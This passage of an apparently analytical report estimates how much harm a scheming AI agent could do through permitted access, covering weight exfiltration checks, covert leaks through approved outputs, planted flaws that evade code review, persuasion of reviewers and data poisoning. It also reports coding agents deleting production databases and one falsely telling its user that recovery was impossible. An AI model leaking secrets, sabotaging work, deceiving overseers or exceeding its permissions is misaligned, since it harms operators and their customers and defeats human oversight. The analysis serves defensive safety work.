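Compression also gives defenders less time to notice a theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed daily probability *p* of detection, so a theft lasting *t* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, a theft lasting 160 days succeeds about 20% of the time. Compressing the weights 16-fold would shorten the theft to 10 days and raise its chance of success to about 90%. Brown and colleagues favour forensic watermarks, which are marks in the weights. They help an owner prove where a stolen copy came from, but they don't reduce the amount that leaves.

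All of this applies to an attacker who can read the weights. The maintenance agent can't read them, because its permissions cover one repository. For most operators, the secrets at risk are those an agent encounters in its work, which are much smaller than the weights.

### Running the model again to check its answers

An upload limit restricts how much data leaves, and inference verification restricts how much of that data can be a hidden message. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. Rinberg and colleagues consider an attacker who fully controls the inference server and hides the model's weights in its answers. An accomplice poses as a customer to receive those answers and can send many prompts of their choice.

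The defence depends on being able to reproduce a model's output. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server picks one using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed should therefore produce almost the same tokens. A separate, trusted server can rerun a random sample of past requests and compare the tokens. An attacker who changes tokens to carry a message will cause mismatches.

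Honest servers also cause some mismatches. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so results can differ slightly when the order of the calculations varies with how busy the server is. This occasionally changes which token is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2% of tokens could change this way. Their method estimates how likely an honest server would be to produce each token and flags the unlikely ones.

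The same counting rule limits how much information can still get out. If the check would accept *A*<sub>*t*</sub> tokens at position *t*, the attacker can send at most log<sub>2</sub> *A*<sub>*t*</sub> bits there without causing a flag. Most positions allow only one token, so they carry no information. In a simplified case where 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, 1,000 tokens can carry about 20 bits.

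Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models of 3 billion to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the information an attacker could extract by more than 99.5%, so a theft would take more than 200 times as long. The estimate deliberately assumes a attacker skilled enough to use every bit that the check would let through. Even so, more information may leak on prompts that an attacker has designed to leave more positions open, which the researchers left to future work.

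In the paper's example of a 1-terabyte model on a service with "1000Gb" of traffic a day, the check raises the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200. Those times are correct if the traffic is 1,000 gigabytes a day. But "Gb" normally means gigabits, and at 1,000 gigabits a day the theft would take eight days without the check and 1,600 with it.

The paper also gives two values for the false-positive rate, the share of honest output that the check wrongly flags. The rate is below 10<sup>−2</sup> (1%) in the abstract but 10<sup>−2</sup>% (0.01%) in the list of contributions. If it applies to each token, as the flagging rule does, an honest 500-token answer would contain about five flagged tokens at the first rate. At the second, only about one answer in 20 would contain any. The claimed slowdown is the same in both places, but the amount of honest output that staff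 might have to investigate differs by a factor of 100.

The 200-day example also assumes the weights can't be compressed. If an attacker could shrink them 16-fold first, the theft would take about 12 days. Nobody has shown that degree of compression on a frontier model, but the possibility matters because Rinberg and colleagues want thefts to take so long that the stolen model is out of date.

The guarantee also requires that the attacker cannot reach the trusted server or the logs, that the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check, and that no information escapes by other means, such as the timing of answers. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that a central challenge is protecting the trusted server from an attacker who has already taken over the main one. One suggestion is to keep the trusted server almost entirely disconnected from other machines. It can be slower than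 the main system because it checks only a sample of answers, and checking an existing answer takes less computing than writing a new one.

### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker might cause so few mismatches that no single answer looks suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues left operators to decide how to combine evidence from many answers. This is hard because a test that runs every day for years will eventually raise a false alarm unless its rules account for the repetition.

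Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, propose a test for detecting weight exfiltration. The operator first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches of various sizes. The test then keeps a score that starts at 1, rises after answers with more or larger mismatches than expected, and falls after answers without them. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. Ville's inequality, a mathematical result, limits the chance that an honest server's score ever gets that high. Allowing for errors in the initial measurements, the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs. This guarantee holds only while the model, the equipment and the general mix of prompts stay as they were during the initial measurements.

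The experiments covered four models and two kinds of attacker, with 1,000 resampled streams of 250 answers in each setting. The weaker attacker doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which token the trusted server will expect. The test caught it in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. The stronger attacker knows the seed and can make its changes resemble an honest server's rounding errors. It can also leak more slowly to be harder to detect. The table gives the share of streams in which the test caught this attacker at three leak rates, in bits per token.

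| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% (0.0069 bits) | 45.9% (0.0182) | 100% (0.0357) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% (0.0096) | 0% (0.0238) | 1.7% (0.0464) |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.6% (0.0103) | 100% (0.0258) | 100% (0.0474) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% (0.0068) | 0% (0.0165) | 0% (0.0304) |

The test raised no false alarms on honest streams. Its weak results came from the two models whose honest answers contained the most mismatches, which made the attacker harder to detect. Both models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that this design amplifies rounding errors, but four models are too few to confirm it.

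Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also compared their test with the flagging method of Rinberg and colleagues, which missed the weaker attacker completely and raised alarms on nearly all honest streams. But they had to choose the alarm rule for that method themselves, and they set it to trigger at the first token in the method's most serious category. The comparison shows that this rule is unsuitable for long monitoring, but it doesn't undermine the limit that Rinberg and colleagues calculated on how much information can leave.

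Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the leaks their test missed may be too slow to steal a whole model but could still expose small secrets. At 0.0304 bits per token, the fastest leak that went undetected in every stream in their test, leaking a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens. Leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the average length in their honest sample for that model. The attacker could send the key several times within the 250 answers.

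### When the model itself chooses the message

Both studies concern a tampered server whose output differs from what the model would have written. Rinberg and colleagues state in a footnote that their scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as "intended behavior". The same reasoning applies to any other secret. If the model's normal behaviour carries the message, the trusted copy will produce it too, and the outputs will match.

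The maintenance agent could, for example, choose its status template based on a password it had read in the code. The trusted server would get the same template when it reran the same model with the same code and seed, so the check would correctly report that nobody had tampered with the original server. Finding the leak would require comparing runs with different passwords, as a test of noninterference does.

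The slowdown of more than 200 times therefore doesn't apply to an agent that takes only approved actions. Verification could limit what an agent sent after it broke its confinement by taking over its own server. An agent that only writes its approved messages can still leak up to 300 bits a day, or less if it has to keep up a normal pattern.

An agent may not be able to use the full capacity of its approved outputs, because it would normally need a reader who knows what its choices mean, and arranging a code with an outsider could itself require a forbidden action. But Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that information can pass between two language models without anyone arranging a code. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded every list that didn't fit a strict format and used the rest to train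 a student, which was another copy of the same original model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

They got a similar result with a teacher whose training had made it behave harmfully. Its students picked up some of that behaviour, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The filters worked, so the lists contained only permitted numbers, but the teacher still chose which ones to write, and its choices reflected the rest of its training.

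The restriction removed words, which people can read, but left a large number of free choices. Under the counting rule, a list of ten numbers from 0 to 999 can carry up to 10 × log<sub>2</sub> 1,000, or about 100 bits, and 10,000 such lists can carry about a million bits. A preference for owls takes up very little of that capacity.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. It also required training, since showing a model the same lists in a prompt didn't pass on the preference. A person reading the maintenance agent's status messages wouldn't absorb anything this way. The finding matters more when an agent's approved outputs are used to train another model, because poisoned data could pass a check of its format and content.

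Restricting what the agent can send and see would reduce the leak more dependably than reading its messages more closely. Cutting the number of templates from eight to two would lower the limit to 100 bits a day. If the company also sent one message a day instead of 100, the limit would fall to one bit. It could also keep passwords and keys out of the repository.

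## How much damage deliberately bad work can do

Unlike the messages that eight templates allow, the harmful patches an agent might write can't be counted, and nobody can work out a patch's damage from its length. An operator can still estimate the damage from bad work using the harm one act does, the chance that someone catches it, and the number of times the agent can repeat it.

### Why one approval covers good and bad work

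Submitting a sound patch and submitting a harmful one that passes the automatic tests count as the same approved action. To tell them apart, someone has to know what the code will do when people use it.

Tests only sample the code's behaviour. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to finish. Developers therefore test a few inputs and assume that the code handles the others the same way. If the code goes wrong on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests will miss the fault 99.9% of the time.

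Tests are less likely to catch deliberately bad code if whoever writes it knows which inputs the tests use. The maintenance agent does, because the tests are in the repository it reads. The company could keep a second set of tests where the agent can't read them, which would bring the odds of catching bad code back towards those for random inputs. Developers can sometimes prove that code behaves correctly on every input, but they first have to write down exactly what correct behaviour is.

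Reviewers usually read the changed lines and some of the code nearby, and they can't see who will run the product next year or what data it will handle. They also have to judge choices that could have innocent explanations. A patch that slows a program might be a reasonable tradeoff for simpler code or deliberate waste, and its text would be identical in both cases.

### What sets the size of the loss

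The harm from bad work depends on what relies on it, so a mistake in the layout of an internal report matters far less than one in login code. It also depends on how easily someone can check the work. A wrong total is easy to find by adding up the figures again, but a poor choice of research direction may look reasonable for months. Damage is worse if it can't be undone, and a small harm matters more if the agent can cause it every day.

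An agent that merely underperforms can do only limited damage. If an honest agent would produce $20,000 worth of maintenance a month, an agent that produces nothing useful costs the company $20,000 a month by comparison, provided nobody relies on the work it failed to do. An agent that adds flaws can cost far more than its work was worth, because the loss then depends on the product and its customers.

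### The loss before someone notices

A simple model shows how these factors combine. Suppose each harmful act costs the company *d*, reviewers catch each act with probability *p*, and the chances are independent. The company withdraws the agent the first time reviewers catch it. The agent gets to a second act only if the first escapes notice, which has probability 1 − *p*, and to a third only if both escape, which has probability (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>. The expected number of acts is therefore

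1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + … = 1/*p*,

and the expected loss, up to and including the act that reviewers catch, is *d*/*p*.

If *d* is $500 and *p* is 2%, the agent commits 50 harmful acts on average, and the expected loss is

$500 / 0.02 = $25,000.

If reviewers always stop the patch they catch before it does any damage, the figure falls slightly, to $24,500.

This is an average for an agent that does harm at every opportunity, so it estimates E[*H* | *S*], the expected harm if the agent is scheming. Reviewers would catch the agent within its first 34 or 35 acts about half the time, and the loss would exceed $74,000 about one time in 20. The average doesn't estimate the residual harm, which is a maximum, and the loss in this model has no maximum unless something else limits the number of acts.

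The assumption that one catch ends the agent's work is optimistic. Honest agents also write bad patches, so a company that finds one will probably fix it and keep using the agent. If it takes three catches before anyone suspects the agent, the expected loss triples to $75,000. If the agent instead commits 30 more acts before the company responds to the first catch, the expected number of acts rises from 50 to 80 and the expected loss to $40,000.

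Uncertainty about *p* also makes the expected loss larger. Suppose the company thinks *p* is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The average is still 2%, but the expected loss is the average of $50,000 and about $16,700, or roughly $33,300. If there is any chance that reviewers can't recognize a certain kind of flaw at all, *p* might be zero, and the expected loss has no limit unless something other than review stops the agent.

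### Small harms and large ones

More damaging acts are usually easier to notice. Whether many small acts do more total damage than a few large ones depends on how fast the chance of being caught, *p*, rises with the damage per act, *d*. The table compares the $500 acts with acts ten times as damaging, under three assumptions about how much more often reviewers would catch the larger ones.

| Cost of each act | Chance of catching it | Expected loss |
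|---|---|---|
| $500 | 2% | $25,000 |
| $5,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| $5,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $5,000 | 60% | about $8,300 |

If the chance of detection, *p*, rises in proportion to the damage an act does, the size of each act doesn't affect the total damage. If *p* rises more slowly than that, large acts do more damage in total, and if it rises faster, small acts do. A company that gives every patch the same ten minutes of review keeps *p* nearly constant, so its greatest expected losses come from the code where one flaw would do the most harm. It would do better to divide the same review time among patches in proportion to the harm a flaw in each could do.

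If the company is certain to notice a large act, but only after the damage is done, many small acts are worse than the large one only if they cost more in total. For example, fifty small acts costing $25,000 in total are worse than one act costing $20,000, but not as bad as one costing $30,000. For very severe harms, the number of acts hardly matters, because a flaw that costs $10 million does that damage the first time.

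A limit on the number of acts puts a ceiling on the total. If the agent has at most *K* opportunities, the expected loss is

*d* × [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>] / *p*,

and the most it can be is *K* × *d*. With 20 opportunities, the expected loss in the example falls to about $8,300 and the maximum is $10,000. With 300 opportunities, which is what the company would allow by capping patches at ten a day for 30 days, the maximum is $150,000, while the expected loss is almost the full $25,000. The shorter limit restricts the agent before reviewers are likely to catch it, whereas the longer one mostly leaves the job to them.

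A time limit therefore works best against harm that builds up slowly, and it can't prevent a single severe act on the first day. The limit has to apply to the model, not just to one run, because if the company replaces the agent every month with another copy that has the same aims, the losses continue. The ceiling is also only as reliable as the estimate of *d*.

### How often reviewers catch flaws

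Experiments on code review show some of what affects *p* for security flaws. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, of whom 71% had at least three years of professional development experience, to review a code change online. The change contained two planted flaws. One revealed sensitive information in an error message, and the other used a cryptographic algorithm that experts consider unsafe. The researchers told participants to assume the code had passed all its tests, as the maintenance agent's patches have.

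Braz and colleagues told three of the four groups of participants to look for security problems and gave the fourth no special instructions. They report that the instruction made people eight times as likely to detect a flaw. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the flaws in the change, made no significant further difference.

People seem to miss flaws partly because they aren't looking for them. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a well-known flaw that was easy to detect. A significant portion of those who had missed it could find it once the researchers told them that the change contained a vulnerability. If three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of finding a flaw, at least one will find it 78% of the time. But if all three check only whether the feature works, the second and third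 may add very little.

Reviewers also miss defects in real projects with established review procedures. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews from Chromium OS, an open-source operating system, in which reviewers identified a security defect with reviews in which they missed one, to find factors that distinguish the two groups. Because the study selected cases of both kinds, it can help explain why reviewers miss defects but can't show what share they miss.

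If reviewers caught 40% of harmful patches, the expected loss from acts that each do $500 of damage would be $1,250 instead of $25,000. But flaws planted by a scheming agent could be harder to spot than the ones in the experiment, which belonged to familiar categories. Employees who know their own product, though, may do better than people reviewing unfamiliar code for a study. These experiments show that review by one person misses many ordinary security flaws, but they don't measure *p* for deliberate sabotage.

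### Persuading the reviewer

An agent that can write freely to the people who check its work might also lower *p* by persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how persuasive current models are. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had.

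The AI systems beat every group of human persuaders. They beat ordinary online workers by 8.2 points and 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points. The debaters included four world champions and had spent about eight hours of paid time preparing. In a later experiment, the AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In another, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, and talking to a canvasser by 6.6%.

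The advantage seems to come from the amount of information the AI can supply. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human message length and speed, its lead over debaters given extra coaching disappeared. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

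Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for code review than for elections, because a reviewer only has to be wrong for the few minutes it takes to approve a patch.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it, but they didn't test this. Their participants discussed public policy and charity with strangers, typically for 10 to 14 minutes. A programmer who can run the code and check the agent's claims might be much harder to persuade. Still, the finding about message length suggests that operators could test limits on how much an agent can write in defence of its work. The maintenance agent's eight templates already limit its status messages, but it can still write explanations in the comments inside a patch.

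### Work that goes into other models

A bad patch harms one product, but an agent that prepares training data can affect every later use of the model trained on that data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) measured how much bad data this would take. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, so ordinary tests can miss them.

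Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

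Earlier researchers assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The new result suggests that clean data dilutes the poison much less than they thought. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. When they taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

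Capping the percentage of training data that an agent is approved to write would therefore do almost nothing to prevent this kind of harm, even if the cap seemed strict. In the largest training run in the study, a 1% cap would have allowed the agent to write 2.6 billion tokens, about 6,200 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents contained.

The *d*/*p* model doesn't fit poisoning well, because the harm doesn't build up one document at a time. In the study, 100 poisoned documents had no effect and 250 had the full effect. This helps anyone who inspects the data before training. If a check had a 2% chance of catching each poisoned document, all 250 would get through only 0.6% of the time. Even a random sample of 1% of the data would have a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned document. A person would notice pages of gibberish, but might not recognize poisoned documents that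 looked like ordinary text.

The experiments don't show how serious the harm could be. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors planted in early training would survive the safety training that companies normally do later. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. Making an agent take harmful actions in particular situations is also much more complex than making a model write gibberish, and might need more examples. And the study concerned human attackers who can alter training data, not an AI agent acting on its own.

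Training can also produce an agent that does bad work even if no one has poisoned the data. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training later sabotaged safety research code in some tests. This is evidence about how the motive for bad work might arise, but it doesn't show how much damage that work could do.

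### How much work agents already do

The possible damage grows with the amount of work agents do. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

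AI is also doing more research work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic says that Claude doesn't work fully autonomously in any area it measured.

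Anthropic, which sells Claude, reported all these figures itself, using measures it chose and its own internal records. It is also unusually keen to use its own agents, so the figures are a poor guide to what other businesses do. They show how much work a scheming model could affect at one developer, but not that any of that work is bad.

The growth in code also affects *p*. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck. If reviewers had the same total time for eight times as much code, each line would get an eighth of the attention. If *p* fell in the same proportion in the earlier example, from 2% to 0.25%, the expected loss would rise from $25,000 to $200,000. The agent would also have more opportunities, so a limit set in days would allow more harmful acts.

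### Reasons to expect smaller losses

Companies can add automated review to human review. Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. If automated review caught a third of harmful patches, the expected total loss from repeated $500 acts would fall to $1,500.

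That calculation holds only if the reviewer is independent. Those bugs were mistakes by Anthropic's engineers, whereas Claude now writes most of the code and also reviews it. In a safety argument that treats Claude as untrusted, a second copy of Claude isn't a separate check, because both copies might share the same aims or blind spots. A model from another developer, conventional testing tools and human specialists would provide more independent checks. Redundancy, such as having two agents solve a problem separately and comparing their answers, likewise protects against a bad result only if the agents are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

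Software can still be checked for flaws after release. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software during the first weeks of a project called Glasswing. Many serious flaws had survived earlier checks, so a planted one could have survived too. But if automated searches become routine, a hidden flaw may not stay hidden for long. Anthropic says the difficulty now is fixing vulnerabilities quickly enough.

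Monitoring individual actions is less useful for this problem, because a flawed patch may look like an ordinary action. In August, a monitor checked every action by the agents on Anthropic's main platform before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to people. According to Mint, Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch gradual patterns across several agents as well as immediate threats. These figures don't measure how much bad work the monitors missed.

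Rollback (restoring an earlier version) reduces the loss from bad work that gets through. If the company can recover a share *r* of each loss, the expected total becomes (1 − *r*) × *d*/*p*, so recovering 80% would reduce $25,000 to $5,000. Most agent actions may be reversible. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports that Anthropic analysed millions of interactions in which its models used tools and found that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. About 73% appeared to have a person involved.

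Reversing an action doesn't always reverse its consequences. Submitting a bad patch might well count as a reversible action because the company can remove the patch in a minute, but the company can't recall customer records that someone copied while the patch was live. To estimate *r*, the company would have to consider what happened between the flaw's release and its removal. It can recover more if it releases changes gradually, starting with a few customers.

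Sustained deception is also difficult because repeated harm is detectable statistically. Suppose honest agents introduce a defect in 5% of patches, so the company expects 15 defects in 300 patches. An agent that deliberately doubled the rate would produce about 30. An honest agent would rarely produce many more than 23 by chance, so the excess would stand out even if every defect looked like an innocent mistake. To avoid detection, the agent would have to do less harm or spread it over a longer time, and a time limit would restrict it further.

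This protection works only if most defects are eventually found and someone counts them. The company also needs a baseline defect rate from honest work, which it may not have if the same model has written nearly all its code for a year. A defect count also doesn't measure severity, so a single flaw that exposed every customer's records would add only one to the total.

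## What accidents and human insiders show about valid access

The estimates for bad work used invented figures, but there are records of real losses caused by AI agents that made serious mistakes and by people who cheated organizations that trusted them. In both kinds of case, the damage came through valid access, meaning access the system accepted, whether or not the system's owner meant to give it. Neither kind is a perfect model of a scheming agent, because the accidents involved no known hostile aim and the people worked at human speed.

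### A database the agent was allowed to change

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from plain-language descriptions. The agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported. This happened during a code freeze, and SaaStr says the agent's instructions to change nothing included eleven warnings in capital letters.

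Lemkin had granted the access without realizing how far it went. SaaStr had assumed the agent's development work was separate from the live data, but both used a single database. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the model, and SaaStr says Replit's platform had no way to enforce one. The agent therefore disobeyed its user without breaking any rule the software enforced.

The only figure for how long the deletion took is "seconds", from a message the agent generated afterwards. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version was impossible. His posts, reproduced by LatestLY, confirm that he recovered the data. If he had believed the agent, the loss might have become permanent. Operators therefore need a way to check what is recoverable without asking the agent.

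A separate development database would have prevented the loss, provided the agent's credentials didn't also give it access to the live one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun to separate the two automatically. An enforced code freeze would also have prevented the loss, but only while it was in effect.

### A password in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and tracking vehicles. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, which its customers relied on. Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway,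 the company that hosted the database.

The agent did this with a token it found in a file unrelated to its task. A token is a string of characters that works as a password for software. Crane had created this one to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over the whole Railway account. Railway's system accepted the token and ran the deletion immediately. When critics suggested that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age.

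Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so they appeared to be gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild those records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April, apparently in full.

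A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane says Railway offered no such token and that every token had full authority. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens it describes limit a program to one workspace, project or environment. They restrict where the program can act more than what it can do there, so a token for managing the live product's domains might still have been able to delete the live database.

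A delay before deletion would have saved the data whichever token the agent found. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that sent the same command directly did not. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The delay works well for a missing database, which people notice at once, but it wouldn't help with a small change to the records that nobody noticed for a month.

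Neither agent was limited to a narrow list of approved actions. Such a list would have ruled out both deletions, but a list with a broad entry such as "run commands" might not have, because that entry can include anything allowed by any password the agent can reach. In the 2026 incidents in which AI laboratories' agents entered outside systems, the agents exceeded their authority rather than misusing authority they held.

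### A minimum, but only for the same access

An accident provides evidence about an adversary because the adversary could do the same thing on purpose. Let *h* be the harm an accident did using some set of permissions. The accident is one of the things those permissions allow, so the residual harm *M* can't be smaller:

*M* ≥ *h*.

This holds regardless of the agent's intent. PocketOS's agent was apparently trying to repair a test environment, but an agent that wanted to ruin the company could have sent the same command.

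The minimum applies only while the circumstances stay the same. Now that Railway delays deletions, the same command no longer destroys a volume at once. The minimum also doesn't apply to the maintenance agent, which can't delete a database. And it depends on what counts as harm. Both victims got their data back, so neither case demonstrates permanent data loss. But the PocketOS case does show that access of that kind was enough to disrupt many small businesses over a weekend.

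The maximum harm could be much higher than the harm in this incident. The Railway token gave access to everything in the account, but the agent deleted only one volume, while trying to solve an unrelated problem. An adversary would have chosen its target to cause damage, and might have preferred to copy or alter the data rather than delete it. PocketOS also benefited from recovery measures that its staff didn't know about, and nobody has reported whether those measures would have survived a deliberate attack.

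Reports of accidents keep appearing, but they don't show how likely such harm is, either. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season. Ten such accidents would be alarming in a thousand sessions but very reassuring in a billion, and nobody reports the sessions in which agents deleted nothing. Even a reliable accident rate wouldn't give the probability that an agent has hostile aims.

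Deletions are easy to see, so they also provide no evidence of how long hidden harm can last. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. Evidence about slower, concealed damage has to come from cases involving human insiders.

### How long employees get away with fraud

The largest collection of such cases is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Occupational fraud means using one's job for personal enrichment by deliberately misusing the employer's resources. Examples include approving false bills, stealing stock and accepting bribes.

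The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The average loss was $1,457,000, 14 times the median, because a minority of cases were enormous. One fraud in five cost at least $1 million. An operator who planned for the median loss would be badly unprepared for losses that large.

Loss rose with time. The third of frauds that came to light within six months had a median loss of $40,000, compared with $1,115,000 for the 5% that lasted more than five years. It also rose with the seniority and number of the people involved:

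| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |
| One person | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two people | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
| Three or more people | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |

Executives have access to more money than clerks do, and they can more easily overrule the people who check them. The figures can't separate the effects of these two advantages. They do fit the argument for narrow permissions, since the people with the least authority did the least damage and their frauds ended soonest.

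Tips exposed 43% of the frauds. Internal audit, the next most common method, exposed 15%, and management review exposed 13%. The *d*/*p* model of bad work assumed that harm comes to light only when a reviewer examines a harmful act, so it left out tips.

These figures may understate how long someone can do harm through valid access, because the 2,402 cases include only frauds that were discovered. The figures may also overstate what permitted actions can do. More than half of the frauds occurred because the employer had no relevant controls or someone overrode existing ones, and an agent that overrode a control would count as breaking enforcement. Only 11% of the cases involved no concealment, and the most common method of concealment was to create false paper documents, which few approved action sets would allow.

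The comparison with human insiders is also limited because an AI agent may have different motives. Someone who steals for personal gain has little reason to damage the company in ways that bring no profit. An agent with other aims might cause that kind of damage too.

### Two years of useful work

Many Linux systems include XZ Utils, a data compression tool that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby project. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless patch in October 2021, then more patches that seem fine even in retrospect. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share control. By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could add changes directly to the project. The Intercept (2024) explains that a co-maintainer didn't need anyone's approval to do this.

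Jia Tan added a backdoor on 23 February 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch. It would have let the attacker run any command on affected computers without logging in. Andres Freund, who wasn't one of the project's maintainers, reported it 34 days later, on 28 March. By then the code had reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, a continuously updated version of Linux, and test versions of some other Linux distributions. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* said Freund had probably found it before anyone used it, but that it was too early to be certain.

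Collin granted Jia Tan's access, though Jia Tan obtained it by deception. The attacker gained the position by contributing useful patches, so anyone who examined Jia Tan's record in 2022 would have found a helpful contributor. This human example shows why a long compliant record is weak evidence about aims. It also shows that actual losses can fall far short of what access allows. The backdoor did little known damage because one person discovered it in time, but the access would have supported attacks on a very large number of machines.

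Requiring a second person to approve every change, the obvious limit, might not have stopped the backdoor. In June 2023 Collin himself accepted a change that could have passed as an innocent improvement and later helped the backdoor work. A reviewer with little time and no reason to be suspicious might have approved the backdoor too.

There was also an early warning on 4 March, when a standard checking tool began to report errors connected with the new code. Four days later, Jia Tan submitted a supposed fix that misdirected attention. A company could easily repeat this mistake by assigning the maintenance agent the bug reports about its own patches. Giving those reports to someone else would take little effort.

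### How agents differ from employees

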